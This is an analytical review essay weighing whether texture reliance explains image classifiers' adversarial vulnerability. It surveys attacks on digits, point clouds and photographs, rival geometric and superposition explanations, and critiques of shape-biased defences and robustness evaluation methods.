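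Wolff and colleagues did not attack the blurred network, but one can calculate what the blur would do to a perturbation. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels, the width they used, leaves a wave that repeats every 4 pixels with only 0.04% of its strength, and one that repeats every 32 pixels with 89%. The blur would block perturbations made of fine detail, but an attacker who knew about it could use broader waves, so measuring how much protection remains would require an adaptive attack.

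### Large changes that keep the label

A direct test of the assumption should measure texture and shape in the same perturbed pictures. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did so for an attack that reverses the usual aim by requiring the change to exceed a set L2 distance while the network keeps the correct label. At each step, the attack raises the network's confidence in that label and moves the picture further from the original if it is too close.

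A ResNet-18 correctly classified every CIFAR-10 picture that Borji used, even at a distance of 16, where many looked like coloured noise. In a pilot study with only five people, human accuracy was 88% at a distance of 2.5, 63% at 5 and 8% at 16. Each figure is based on 12 to 19 answers, so the intermediate values are very uncertain, but people clearly could not recognise most of the pictures at the largest distance.

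Borji compared the edges and texture of the original and altered pictures. The edge score measures how well their edge maps agree, and the texture score measures how similar the pictures are in which shades of grey occur near each other. Both scores are 1 when nothing has changed.

| L2 distance | Edge agreement | Texture similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
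| 8 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Measured texture similarity had disappeared by a distance of 5, when edge agreement was still 0.45. Borji concludes that the attack destroys texture much faster than shape. However, the two scores use different scales, and even unrelated edge maps overlap a little by chance. Another texture measure, based on the Gram matrices used in style transfer, hardly changed. Borji dismisses this measure because overall colour dominates it. That may be right, but the conclusion still depends on the choice of measure.

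If useful shape survives in these pictures, a network that favours shape should recognise them better than one that favours texture. Borji tested this with a small vision transformer, since earlier studies had found that transformers favour shape more than convolutional networks do. The transformer did worse than VGG-11, a second convolutional network. At every distance from 2.5 upwards, it kept a share of its normal accuracy that was 8 to 11 percentage points lower. VGG-11 may have had an advantage because the attack targeted another convolutional network, which probably uses similar cues. A small transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 may also favour shape less than the larger ones in earlier studies.

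A network trained only on edge maps also did badly, recognising 60% of the original pictures but only 19% of those perturbed at a distance of 5. The remaining edges were therefore of little use to it, which supports the earlier caution against concluding too much from the panda's intact edge map.

Most of these changes are also far larger than the perturbations the texture explanation concerns. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, which lies between the first two rows of the table. At a distance of 1, edges had changed slightly more than texture, while at 2.5 texture had changed more than edges. The measurements therefore do not clearly show that perturbations of the usual size corrupt texture and leave shape intact. They also come from an attack designed to preserve the network's answer rather than change it.

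## Adversarial examples where there is no texture

Photographs contain both texture and shape, so it is hard to tell which one an attack exploits. Handwritten digits, line drawings and three-dimensional point clouds contain little or no texture. If networks are fragile because they rely on texture, those trained on these inputs should be hard to fool.

### Digits and drawings

An MNIST digit is a white stroke on a black background, with a few grey pixels along its edges. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked digit classifiers with their single-step method, changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because the strokes contrast so strongly with the background. A classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. The attack raised the error rate of a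 similar model, which only had to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

A defender of the texture explanation could point out that the attack adds a pattern to the flat black and white areas. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a budget of 0.3 and lowered its accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 18.7%. When they converted the pictures to pure black and white, accuracy at the same budget was 86.2%. If the cutoff lies halfway between black and white, a change of 0.3 cannot flip a fully black or white pixel, so this step erases the pattern from the flat areas. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from the added pattern. But LeNet cannot have learned to rely on surface texture from digits that have none, so its sensitivity to the pattern must have another source.

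Edge maps give similar results. Borji trained one network on edge maps alone and let the attacker alter them directly. Its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 42.3% under PGD with a budget of 8/255, and to zero at 32/255. The accuracy of a network trained on the original pictures fell from 93.0% to 34.1% and 11.3% at the same budgets. Using edge maps instead of the original pictures therefore helped a little against the smaller attack and did harm against the larger one. Edge maps can still contain traces of texture, such as the edges of a zebra's stripes.

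Sketches drawn by people contain even less texture. *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (2024) describes an attack that estimates how much each stroke contributes to the network's label, then deletes a short stroke to change that label. The attack adds no pattern, but it does change the drawing's shape, so a wrong answer is clearly a mistake only if people would still name the original object.

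### Point clouds

A point cloud is a list of positions on an object's surface, such as a laser scanner produces. It has no colour or brightness, so an attacker can only move, add or delete points. Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet, a widely used point-cloud network, on computer models of objects such as chairs, bottles and aeroplanes. Each object consisted of 1,024 points, scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. For 250 objects and nine wrong labels each, the attack always produced the chosen label. The average L2 distance was 0.30, which corresponds to a typical movement per point of

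$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{1024}} \approx 0.009$$

or about 1% of the ball's radius. For comparison, 1,024 points spread evenly over the surface of that ball would lie about 0.1 apart.

The attack also succeeded every time when it added new points instead of moving the original ones. It added 51 or 88 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured the change. However, attacks on point clouds rarely transferred to other networks. Clouds with moved points fooled a second PointNet, trained from a different random start, only 5.5% of the time.

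Later attacks moved fewer points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) reports success rates above 89% from moving 4% of the points. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, looked for small groups of points that do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Their attack succeeded every time against four networks:

| Network | Points moved, out of 1,024 | L2 distance |
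|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 | 0.52 |
| Mamba3D | 49 | 1.01 |
| Point Transformer | 52 | 0.80 |
| DGCNN | 62 | 1.38 |

Moving only two points still fooled PointNet 88% of the time, though each point then had to move much further. Tang and colleagues also 3D-printed small patches, attached them to printed objects and scanned the result. PointNet misclassified the patched objects they show in the paper. They judged how noticeable the changes were by measuring distance and smoothness, which may not match what people notice.

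Some attacks are designed to preserve an object's geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) reports that one of them reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 2.5%, and that adversarial training raised it only to 3.7%. Speech has no visual shape or texture, but speech-to-text systems are vulnerable too. Xiang and colleagues cite targeted attacks on them by Carlini and Wagner (2018).

### The defender's reply

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fooled because they rely on surface texture. They fit better with the global-shape version of the explanation, in which networks are fooled because they rely on local evidence of any kind. A digit network may recognise a 7 by its top corner, regardless of how the strokes fit together, and a point-cloud network may recognise a chair by a small patch of curved surface.

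PointNet is a difficult case for this reply. It computes features for each point separately, then keeps the highest value of each feature across the whole cloud. It does not compare neighbouring points directly, so it is poorly suited to detecting surface patterns or short contours. It mostly registers which regions of space the object occupies. A defender could still say that a record of occupied regions is a list of positions and does not represent how parts relate.

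Comparing the other networks doesn't help the defender much either. According to *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025), DGCNN emphasises local geometry, while Point Transformer captures both local and global shape. Tang and colleagues had to move more points, and move them further in total, to fool DGCNN than to fool Point Transformer, the opposite of what we would expect if relying on local evidence were the weakness. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the global-shape version.

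A cleaner experiment would make arrangement the only clue. Every picture would contain a ring and a bar, placed far apart at a random position, and a network would learn to tell whether the bar is above or below the ring. No small patch gives the answer, so a network that classifies new pictures correctly must use arrangement. A second network with the same design would learn a local distinction from the same kind of pictures, such as whether the bar has a notch. The notch would have to be large enough that its size alone didn't decide the result, and neither network would receive adversarial training. If the global-shape version is right, the first network should keep much more of its accuracy than the second under an adaptive attack with the same budget. None of the attacks described above provides this comparison.

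### Many small changes that add up

The oldest rival explanation, the linear argument, is that tiny changes of size $\epsilon$ to many inputs add up and shift a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, where the $w_i$ are its weights.

Suppose a digit picture has 784 pixels, every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. The attack shifts the score by $0.25 \times 784 \times 0.02 = 3.92$. If a score of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence in a 7, the attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the confidence to 13%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only $0.25 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 here and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

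But having many inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile. A classifier that tells all-white from all-black pictures by their average brightness has weights of 1/784, which sum to 1. The same attack shifts its score by 0.25, while the two classes' scores are 1 apart, at any resolution. In general, the attack can move a typical picture across a boundary midway between two classes if the classes differ by less than $2\epsilon$ per pixel, averaged according to the weights. Handwritten 3s and 7s probably meet this condition because people draw them in different places and at different angles, so few individual pixels separate them reliably. Variation in shape can therefore make a classifier fragile even without texture.

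Deep networks are not linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued only that they are close enough for small changes to an image to add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this for networks built from linear pieces. An image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the network's output changed slope more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This refutes the strict form of the argument, that a network is exactly linear around each image. But a function can change slope many times and keep rising, so small changes may still add up.

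### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used no pictures in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input was a list of 500 numbers representing a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network had to identify which sphere the point was on.

A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors with an attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

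A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and it assigns a point $z$ (the input after a rotation) to the inner sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but at least 325 of its 500 $\alpha_i$ were outside this range.

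If half the values were 1.1 and the other half 0.5, all of them would be wrong. The network would still classify a random point on the inner sphere correctly, because almost exactly half of the point's squared length is in each group, so the errors cancel and the sum is about 0.8. To get a wrong answer, a point needs 83% of its squared length in the first group. That is more than ten standard deviations from the average, so it practically never happens by chance. But an attacker can produce such a point by moving a typical one a distance of about 0.36.

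Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this task any classifier with a given error rate must have errors close to most points, however it works. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, this is about 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in a million only doubles it, to about 0.21.

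Photographs don't fill their space as evenly as points on a sphere, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies 6.6 away from them on average. The errors of a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so geometry alone would allow digit classifiers to be far more robust than they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

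### Features that share neurons

A more recent proposal looks inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of the neurons' responses. With more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network reads feature $j$ as

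$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

This sum is called interference, and it usually stays small because an ordinary input activates few features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. Their small networks had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Even when the features' directions are spread as evenly as possible, any two overlap by about 0.2. The linear argument therefore applies to features as it does to pixels. If an attacker changes 99 of the features by 0.02 each, with the right signs, the reading of the remaining feature shifts by $99 \times 0.02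 \times 0.2 \approx 0.4$.

Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how many features were active at once, and vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's responses from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But those versions may retain less information, which would also make reconstruction easier. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be other causes.

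Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea with inputs that were only lists of evidence for each class. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the theory predicted.

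Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final classification. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, interference between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, but successful attacks still existed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for fragility. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the formula for the attack doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

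### Too many inputs count as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate how many directions the set of inputs that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence extends in. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. For a standard network, the "cat" set extended in about 3,060 of them, while photographs of one category varied in only about 10. Because the set extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog lies close to an input that the network labels "cat".

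Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller sets. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, and random samples looked like the right animal to people only when they came from some of these networks' smallest sets.

The correlation may be partly built into the method. To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and change it until the network is confident. If small changes are enough, the sample stays close to the noise and keeps nearly all its dimensions. A high dimension count may therefore be another measure of fragility, not its cause. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because it uses only photographs, although people would call many other images cats.

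### What is left for texture

Texture could still be a contributing cause under any of these rival explanations. The linear argument suggests how, because it implies that a classifier is easiest to attack when it relies on evidence that is faint at each pixel and spread over many pixels, as fine fur or grass often is. Surfaces also contain far more pixels than outlines, as Borji points out. But a faint outline, like that of the grey cat on the grey sofa, is just as vulnerable to attack.

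Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, with spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of its input and still make only about one error in $10^{14}$. This suggests that training gives a network little reason to use all the evidence. Texture may be incomplete evidence that works well on photographs, as a few strokes may be on digits.

Stevinson and colleagues add that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. If that weakness is texture in photographs, a network that stopped using texture would force attackers to make somewhat larger changes, but only as large as the next weakness requires. Digit and point-cloud networks show that other weaknesses exist, so the gain in robustness should be limited. Researchers can only find out how large it is by reducing a network's reliance on texture and attacking it again.

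## Training networks to use shape and then attacking them

Several groups have tested the texture explanation by training networks to rely more on shape, mostly without adversarial training, and then attacking them. If relying on texture makes networks fragile, these networks should be harder to fool. Such tests are easy to get wrong, because a weak attack makes any network look robust.

### What makes such a test sound

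Robust accuracy $R(\epsilon)$ is strictly the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run one attack and count the images it fails to fool. That count can only be too high:

$$R(\epsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any particular attack with budget } \epsilon$$

A successful attack proves that the network is fragile on that image, so even a crude attack can refute a claim of robustness. Supporting the claim requires testing the network against the strongest attack anyone can design, since an attack can fail just because it searched badly.

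A sound test should keep the architecture fixed, state the attack's budget, and confirm that training increased the network's reliance on shape. The attack should be adaptive, take many steps, and follow the gradient through every part of the defence.

The researchers should also check that the defence doesn't merely hide its gradient. If a defence rounds each pixel to black or white, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no information, although a slightly larger change might flip the label. One warning sign is that a single-step attack does more damage than a many-step one. Others are that a larger budget stops helping the attacker, or that perturbations made on another network work better than those made on the defended one. A budget of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat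 grey, so if a network still does well under such an attack, the attack is broken.

### One pattern for every picture

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, attacked versions of ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on Stylized ImageNet (whose textures no longer predict the label), or on both. They used universal perturbations. Instead of fitting a new pattern to each picture, the attacker looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that raises the loss over the whole collection:

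$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_i L(x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The table shows accuracy with a budget of 10/255.

| Training pictures | No attack | Pattern fitted to this network | Pattern fitted to the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 7.7% | 51.7% |
| Both | 74.6% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Training on stylised pictures gave practically no protection, even though the attack had to use the same pattern on 50,000 pictures. That restriction makes the negative result stronger evidence, because an attacker who could fit a pattern to each picture would do at least as well.

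The pattern made for the ordinary network lowered the stylised network's accuracy by only about 8 percentage points (last column). Anyone who had tested the stylised network with only that pattern would have wrongly reported a large gain in robustness. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training changes which features a network is vulnerable to but leaves it vulnerable. A fourth network supports this reading. It was trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures and then again on ordinary photographs, and the patterns that fooled it looked much like those that fooled the ordinary network.

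They also propose a defence that averages the predictions of the three networks in the table. It kept 20.4% accuracy on the worst pattern they had made. But they had fitted every pattern to a single network, so the averaged defence, unlike the single networks, was never tested against a pattern made to fool it.

This is good evidence against the texture version of the explanation. It is weaker evidence against the global-shape version, because stylised training hardly improves a network's use of arrangement.

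### The same kind of pictures with different labels

Stylised training changes the pictures a network sees as well as the cue it has to use, so any change in robustness could come from either. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, used a design that separates the two. They blended pairs of training photographs by style transfer, giving a chimpanzee the texture of a lemon, for instance, and added the blends to the ordinary training set. One network learned to call this picture "chimpanzee" and another learned to call it "lemon". A third, which they call debiased, learned a mixture of the two labels:

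$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

Debiased training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 27.4%, and that of the much deeper ResNet-152 from 25.2% to 39.6%. The attack had a large budget, 16/255, but it was only the single-step fast gradient sign method. The gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the effect of changing pixels by 16 brightness levels. Gavrikov and Keuper reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 18.4% with a 40-step PGD attack and a budget of 0.5/255. The single-step attack needed 32 times that budget to do about as much damage, so the results for debiased training are weak evidence of how the networks would fare against a competent attacker with the same 16/255 budget.

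Even under this weak attack, shape doesn't look like the main factor. Li, Yu and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 with one trained using CutMix and MoEx, two methods that blend pairs of training pictures without separating shape from texture. The CutMix and MoEx network had 41.0% accuracy under attack, although it recognised only 5.0% of stylised pictures, fewer than the ordinary network's 7.4%. The network trained only on stylised pictures recognised 56.2% of them, but its accuracy under attack was 5.6%.

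Fortunately, Gavrikov and Keuper included all three kinds of label in their own tests, with the 40-step attack:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | No attack | PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Blends with texture labels | 0.20 | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| Blends with shape labels | 0.28 | 76.2% | 25.2% |
| Blends with mixed labels | 0.26 | 76.9% | 26.0% |

This is probably the cleanest evidence that reliance on texture contributes to fragility. The network trained with shape labels and the one trained with texture labels used the same kind of pictures and are almost equally accurate on ordinary ones, but the network trained with shape labels retained 8 points more accuracy under attack.

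The effect is small, though. The perturbation budget is a sixteenth of the common 8/255, and adversarial training with the same budget raised accuracy under attack to 65.1%. The network with mixed labels did at least as well as the one with shape labels, which counts against the idea that more shape is always better. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

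The attack used an oddly large step size of 2/255, four times the budget, so each step pushed every pixel to one end of its permitted range. Smaller steps might have fooled the networks on more pictures, and might have changed the gaps between the networks.

### Giving the network edges

A more direct way to make a network use shape is to show it only shape. Borji trained a network on edge maps of clean pictures. At test time, Canny, a conventional edge detector, made a new edge map from the attacked picture, and the network classified that map. Without adversarial training, the system still labelled 93.4% of MNIST digits correctly under a PGD attack of 64/255, while a network that took the digit images themselves as input fell to 0.8%.

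However, the Canny detector has no usable gradient, because each pixel in its output is either an edge or not, so the attack couldn't be fitted to the whole system. The results on CIFAR-10 show one of the warning signs, since quadrupling the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 only reduced the edge system's accuracy from 25.9% to 25.3%.

A simplified detector shows when an on-off decision protects against attack. Suppose it marks an edge wherever two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 0.20. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lighten one pixel and darken the other, changing their difference by up to 0.063. Boundaries with a contrast between about 0.14 and 0.26 can then appear or disappear, while stronger ones are safe. The strokes of a digit differ from their background by nearly 1, so edge detection defends them against small attacks. Photographs contain many boundaries faint enough for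 an attacker to change. At 64/255 even digits are vulnerable, since the attacker can create false edges by lightening single background pixels to 0.25.

Borji recognised the problem and tried two adaptive attacks. The first replaced Canny with HED, an edge detector that is a neural network and therefore has a gradient. On photographs from ten ImageNet categories, attacks of 8/255 completely fooled a classifier trained on HED's edges. The second used a network trained to imitate Canny on MNIST, and attacks on this imitation also worked very well. But when Borji passed the attacked pictures from either experiment to the real Canny system, it still classified most of them correctly.

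Borji counts this as a success for the defence and attributes it to Canny's binary output. That explanation undermines the case that relying on shape makes a network robust, because the classifier behind HED also relied on edges and failed completely. Canny's hard threshold seems to have protected the system.

The Canny detector may not protect the network for long, either. Both attacks were fitted to a stand-in and then tried on the real system. A stronger attack would run the real detector at every step to check whether the label had changed, and use the stand-in only to compute the gradient. None of Borji's adaptive attacks did this.

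Borji's other defence without adversarial training uses an image generator to turn the edge map back into a picture, then classifies that picture. He argues that an adaptive attack may not be feasible, because the generator would visibly fail. But an attacker only needs the classifier to give a wrong label, and nobody has to look at the generated picture. Borji notes that Athalye and colleagues broke earlier defences that used generators to clean up attacked pictures, but he attributes those defences' weakness to a reliance on texture.

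The best results come from combining edges with adversarial training, so they can't show what shape does alone. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pictures alone gave 45.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adding the edge map as an extra input channel gave 66.1%, but only when the system discarded the attacked edge channel and drew a new one from the attacked picture. Without this step, accuracy was 15.5%. The 66.1% figure is a poor test of robustness because much of the attack's effect was apparently confined to the discarded channel. An adaptive attacker would change only the picture and take the redrawing into account. When Borji added redrawn edges to a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, accuracy under attack rose only from 44.9% to 45.2%.

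*Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* also proposes two systems that force networks to use edges, EdgeNetRob and EdgeGANRob. *Shift from Texture bias to Shape bias* (2023) bends the edges of objects in the training pictures and reports better robustness to adversarial attacks, hidden triggers planted in training data, and common corruptions. Systems that compute edges before classifying need the same scrutiny as Borji's, because the edge step may block the gradient that attacks use. Bending edges only during training adds no such step at test time, so that method is easier to test properly.

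### A developmental visual diet

The largest recent increase in shape bias comes from a method inspired by infancy. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put networks through a similar sequence. Each stage of training corresponds to an age between birth and 25 years, and a program alters the training pictures to match it in three ways:

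- It blurs the picture according to how sharply people see at that age.
- It fades the colours towards grey.
- It splits the picture into waves of different frequencies and deletes those whose strength falls below a threshold.

The threshold at age $t$, in months, is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the picture's strongest wave and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how severe the filter is at birth, and $\lambda$ sets how fast it relaxes. In the balanced version of the diet, $\beta$ is 0.0001, so the program never deletes a wave with more than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. All the tests used ordinary sharp pictures.

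An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 0.34. The mildest version of the diet raised it to 0.70, the balanced version to 0.83 and the strongest to 0.90, close to the adult score of 0.96. The mildest version also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the balanced one lowered it by about 4 points.

Lu and colleagues then attacked the balanced version with full access to its gradients. The table shows accuracy at the largest budget they used for each attack. The fast gradient method is a single-step attack like the fast gradient sign method, and its budget is presumably an L2 distance.

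| Attack | Largest budget | Ordinary training | Developmental diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 11% | 39% |
| Fast gradient method | 0.3 | 13% | 32% |

These gains are substantial, and there is no obvious sign that they come from a hidden gradient. The diet changes only the training pictures, so it adds nothing at test time that could hide the gradient from an attacker, and PGD did at least as much damage as the single-step attack.

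The perturbation budgets are tiny, however. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked picture in an ordinary file would round the perturbation away. The usual budget, 8/255, is about thirty times larger. Accuracy has already fallen from around 60% to 39% at 0.001, so little would probably remain at 8/255.

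Lu and colleagues use the term "black-box attacks" for three kinds of random noise. These involve no search for a weakness, so they belong with blur and fog. For comparison with adversarial training, they also trained networks on PGD attacks of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against the gradient-based attacks but worse than the diet against random noise. With strong impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the diet gave about twice their accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that the diet is a competitive alternative that needs less than a quarter of the computing time. That may be true for ordinary image degradation, but a defence against attackers has to be judged on attacks that search for a weakness.

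The remaining gains may come from the networks' use of shape. Robustness rose with shape bias from the mildest version of the diet to the strongest, as the texture explanation predicts. The contrast filter also contributed most to both robustness and shape bias. On its own it gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone.

But the contrast filter could make a network more robust without any help from shape. The filter deletes faint waves from the training pictures, so the network cannot use them for much of its training. Adversarial perturbations are also faint patterns. A network that learned to ignore such patterns would be harder to attack and would pay less attention to fine texture, so its robustness and shape bias would rise together without either causing the other.

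To choose between these readings, we can look at a network that reached a high shape bias in another way. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 0.81, close to that of the network trained on the balanced diet. Gavrikov and Keuper found that it was 12.3% accurate under attack, compared with 18.4% for an ordinary network. The training data and budgets differ between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that the filter matters more than the shape bias.

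The diet is also the best candidate for a test of the global-shape version. Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a medieval village, together form the shape of a cat or a teapot. The strongest version of the diet, trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures. It therefore seems to use shape on a larger scale than a network trained on stylised pictures does. However, hidden shapes tend to stand out when a picture is blurred, so a network trained on blurred pictures early on may simply have learned to ignore fine detail. A score on visual anagrams would be more informative.

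### Corruptions are a different test

Much of the optimism about shape comes from tests with fog, blur, noise and other common corruptions, usually on a benchmark called ImageNet-C. A corruption $c$ comes from a fixed list, whereas an attacker fits the perturbation to the network. If $f$ is the classifier and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the two scores are

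$$\text{corruption accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(c(x))=y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\min_{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Robustness to common corruptions is measured as an average, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst case, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other. In tests by Gavrikov and Keuper, a ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, got 59.5% on ImageNet-C and 40.4% under PGD. One trained adversarially with a budget of 4/255 got 33.7% on ImageNet-C and 61.2% under PGD.

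Shape does not explain even the improved robustness to corruptions. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues tested the components of the stylised pictures that had seemed to help. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories, using edge maps, stylised photographs and combinations of the two. Every version except the ordinary network then had a second stage of training that also included ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

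| Training pictures besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but it was slightly less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. All the training that helped used varied styles, and the two best networks were trained on pictures in varied styles that still looked roughly like photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation acts as strong data augmentation,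 with shape bias as a by-product.

In another experiment they froze all the filters of an ordinarily trained network and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to the filters' responses. Adjusting these for blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%, and adjusting them for stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had therefore already learned features that represent shape and features that remain useful under blur, but gave them little weight, as Hermann and colleagues had found for shape.

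Shape bias and corruption robustness can still rise together. *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (2023) reports networks that encode more shape information than those of Li, Yu and colleagues and also do better on ImageNet-C. The edge-map result shows only that encoding more shape is not enough by itself to improve robustness, but that contradicts the simple causal claim.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

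Gavrikov and Keuper's full collection contains 48 networks, all trained only on ImageNet. Among those without adversarial training, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be better at recognising sketches, paintings and stylised pictures, but not more accurate under attack. Across all 48, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

A few of the networks show how loose the connection is. NoisyMix and noise training both add random noise to the training pictures. The modern recipe is an improved training schedule from the makers of the PyTorch software.

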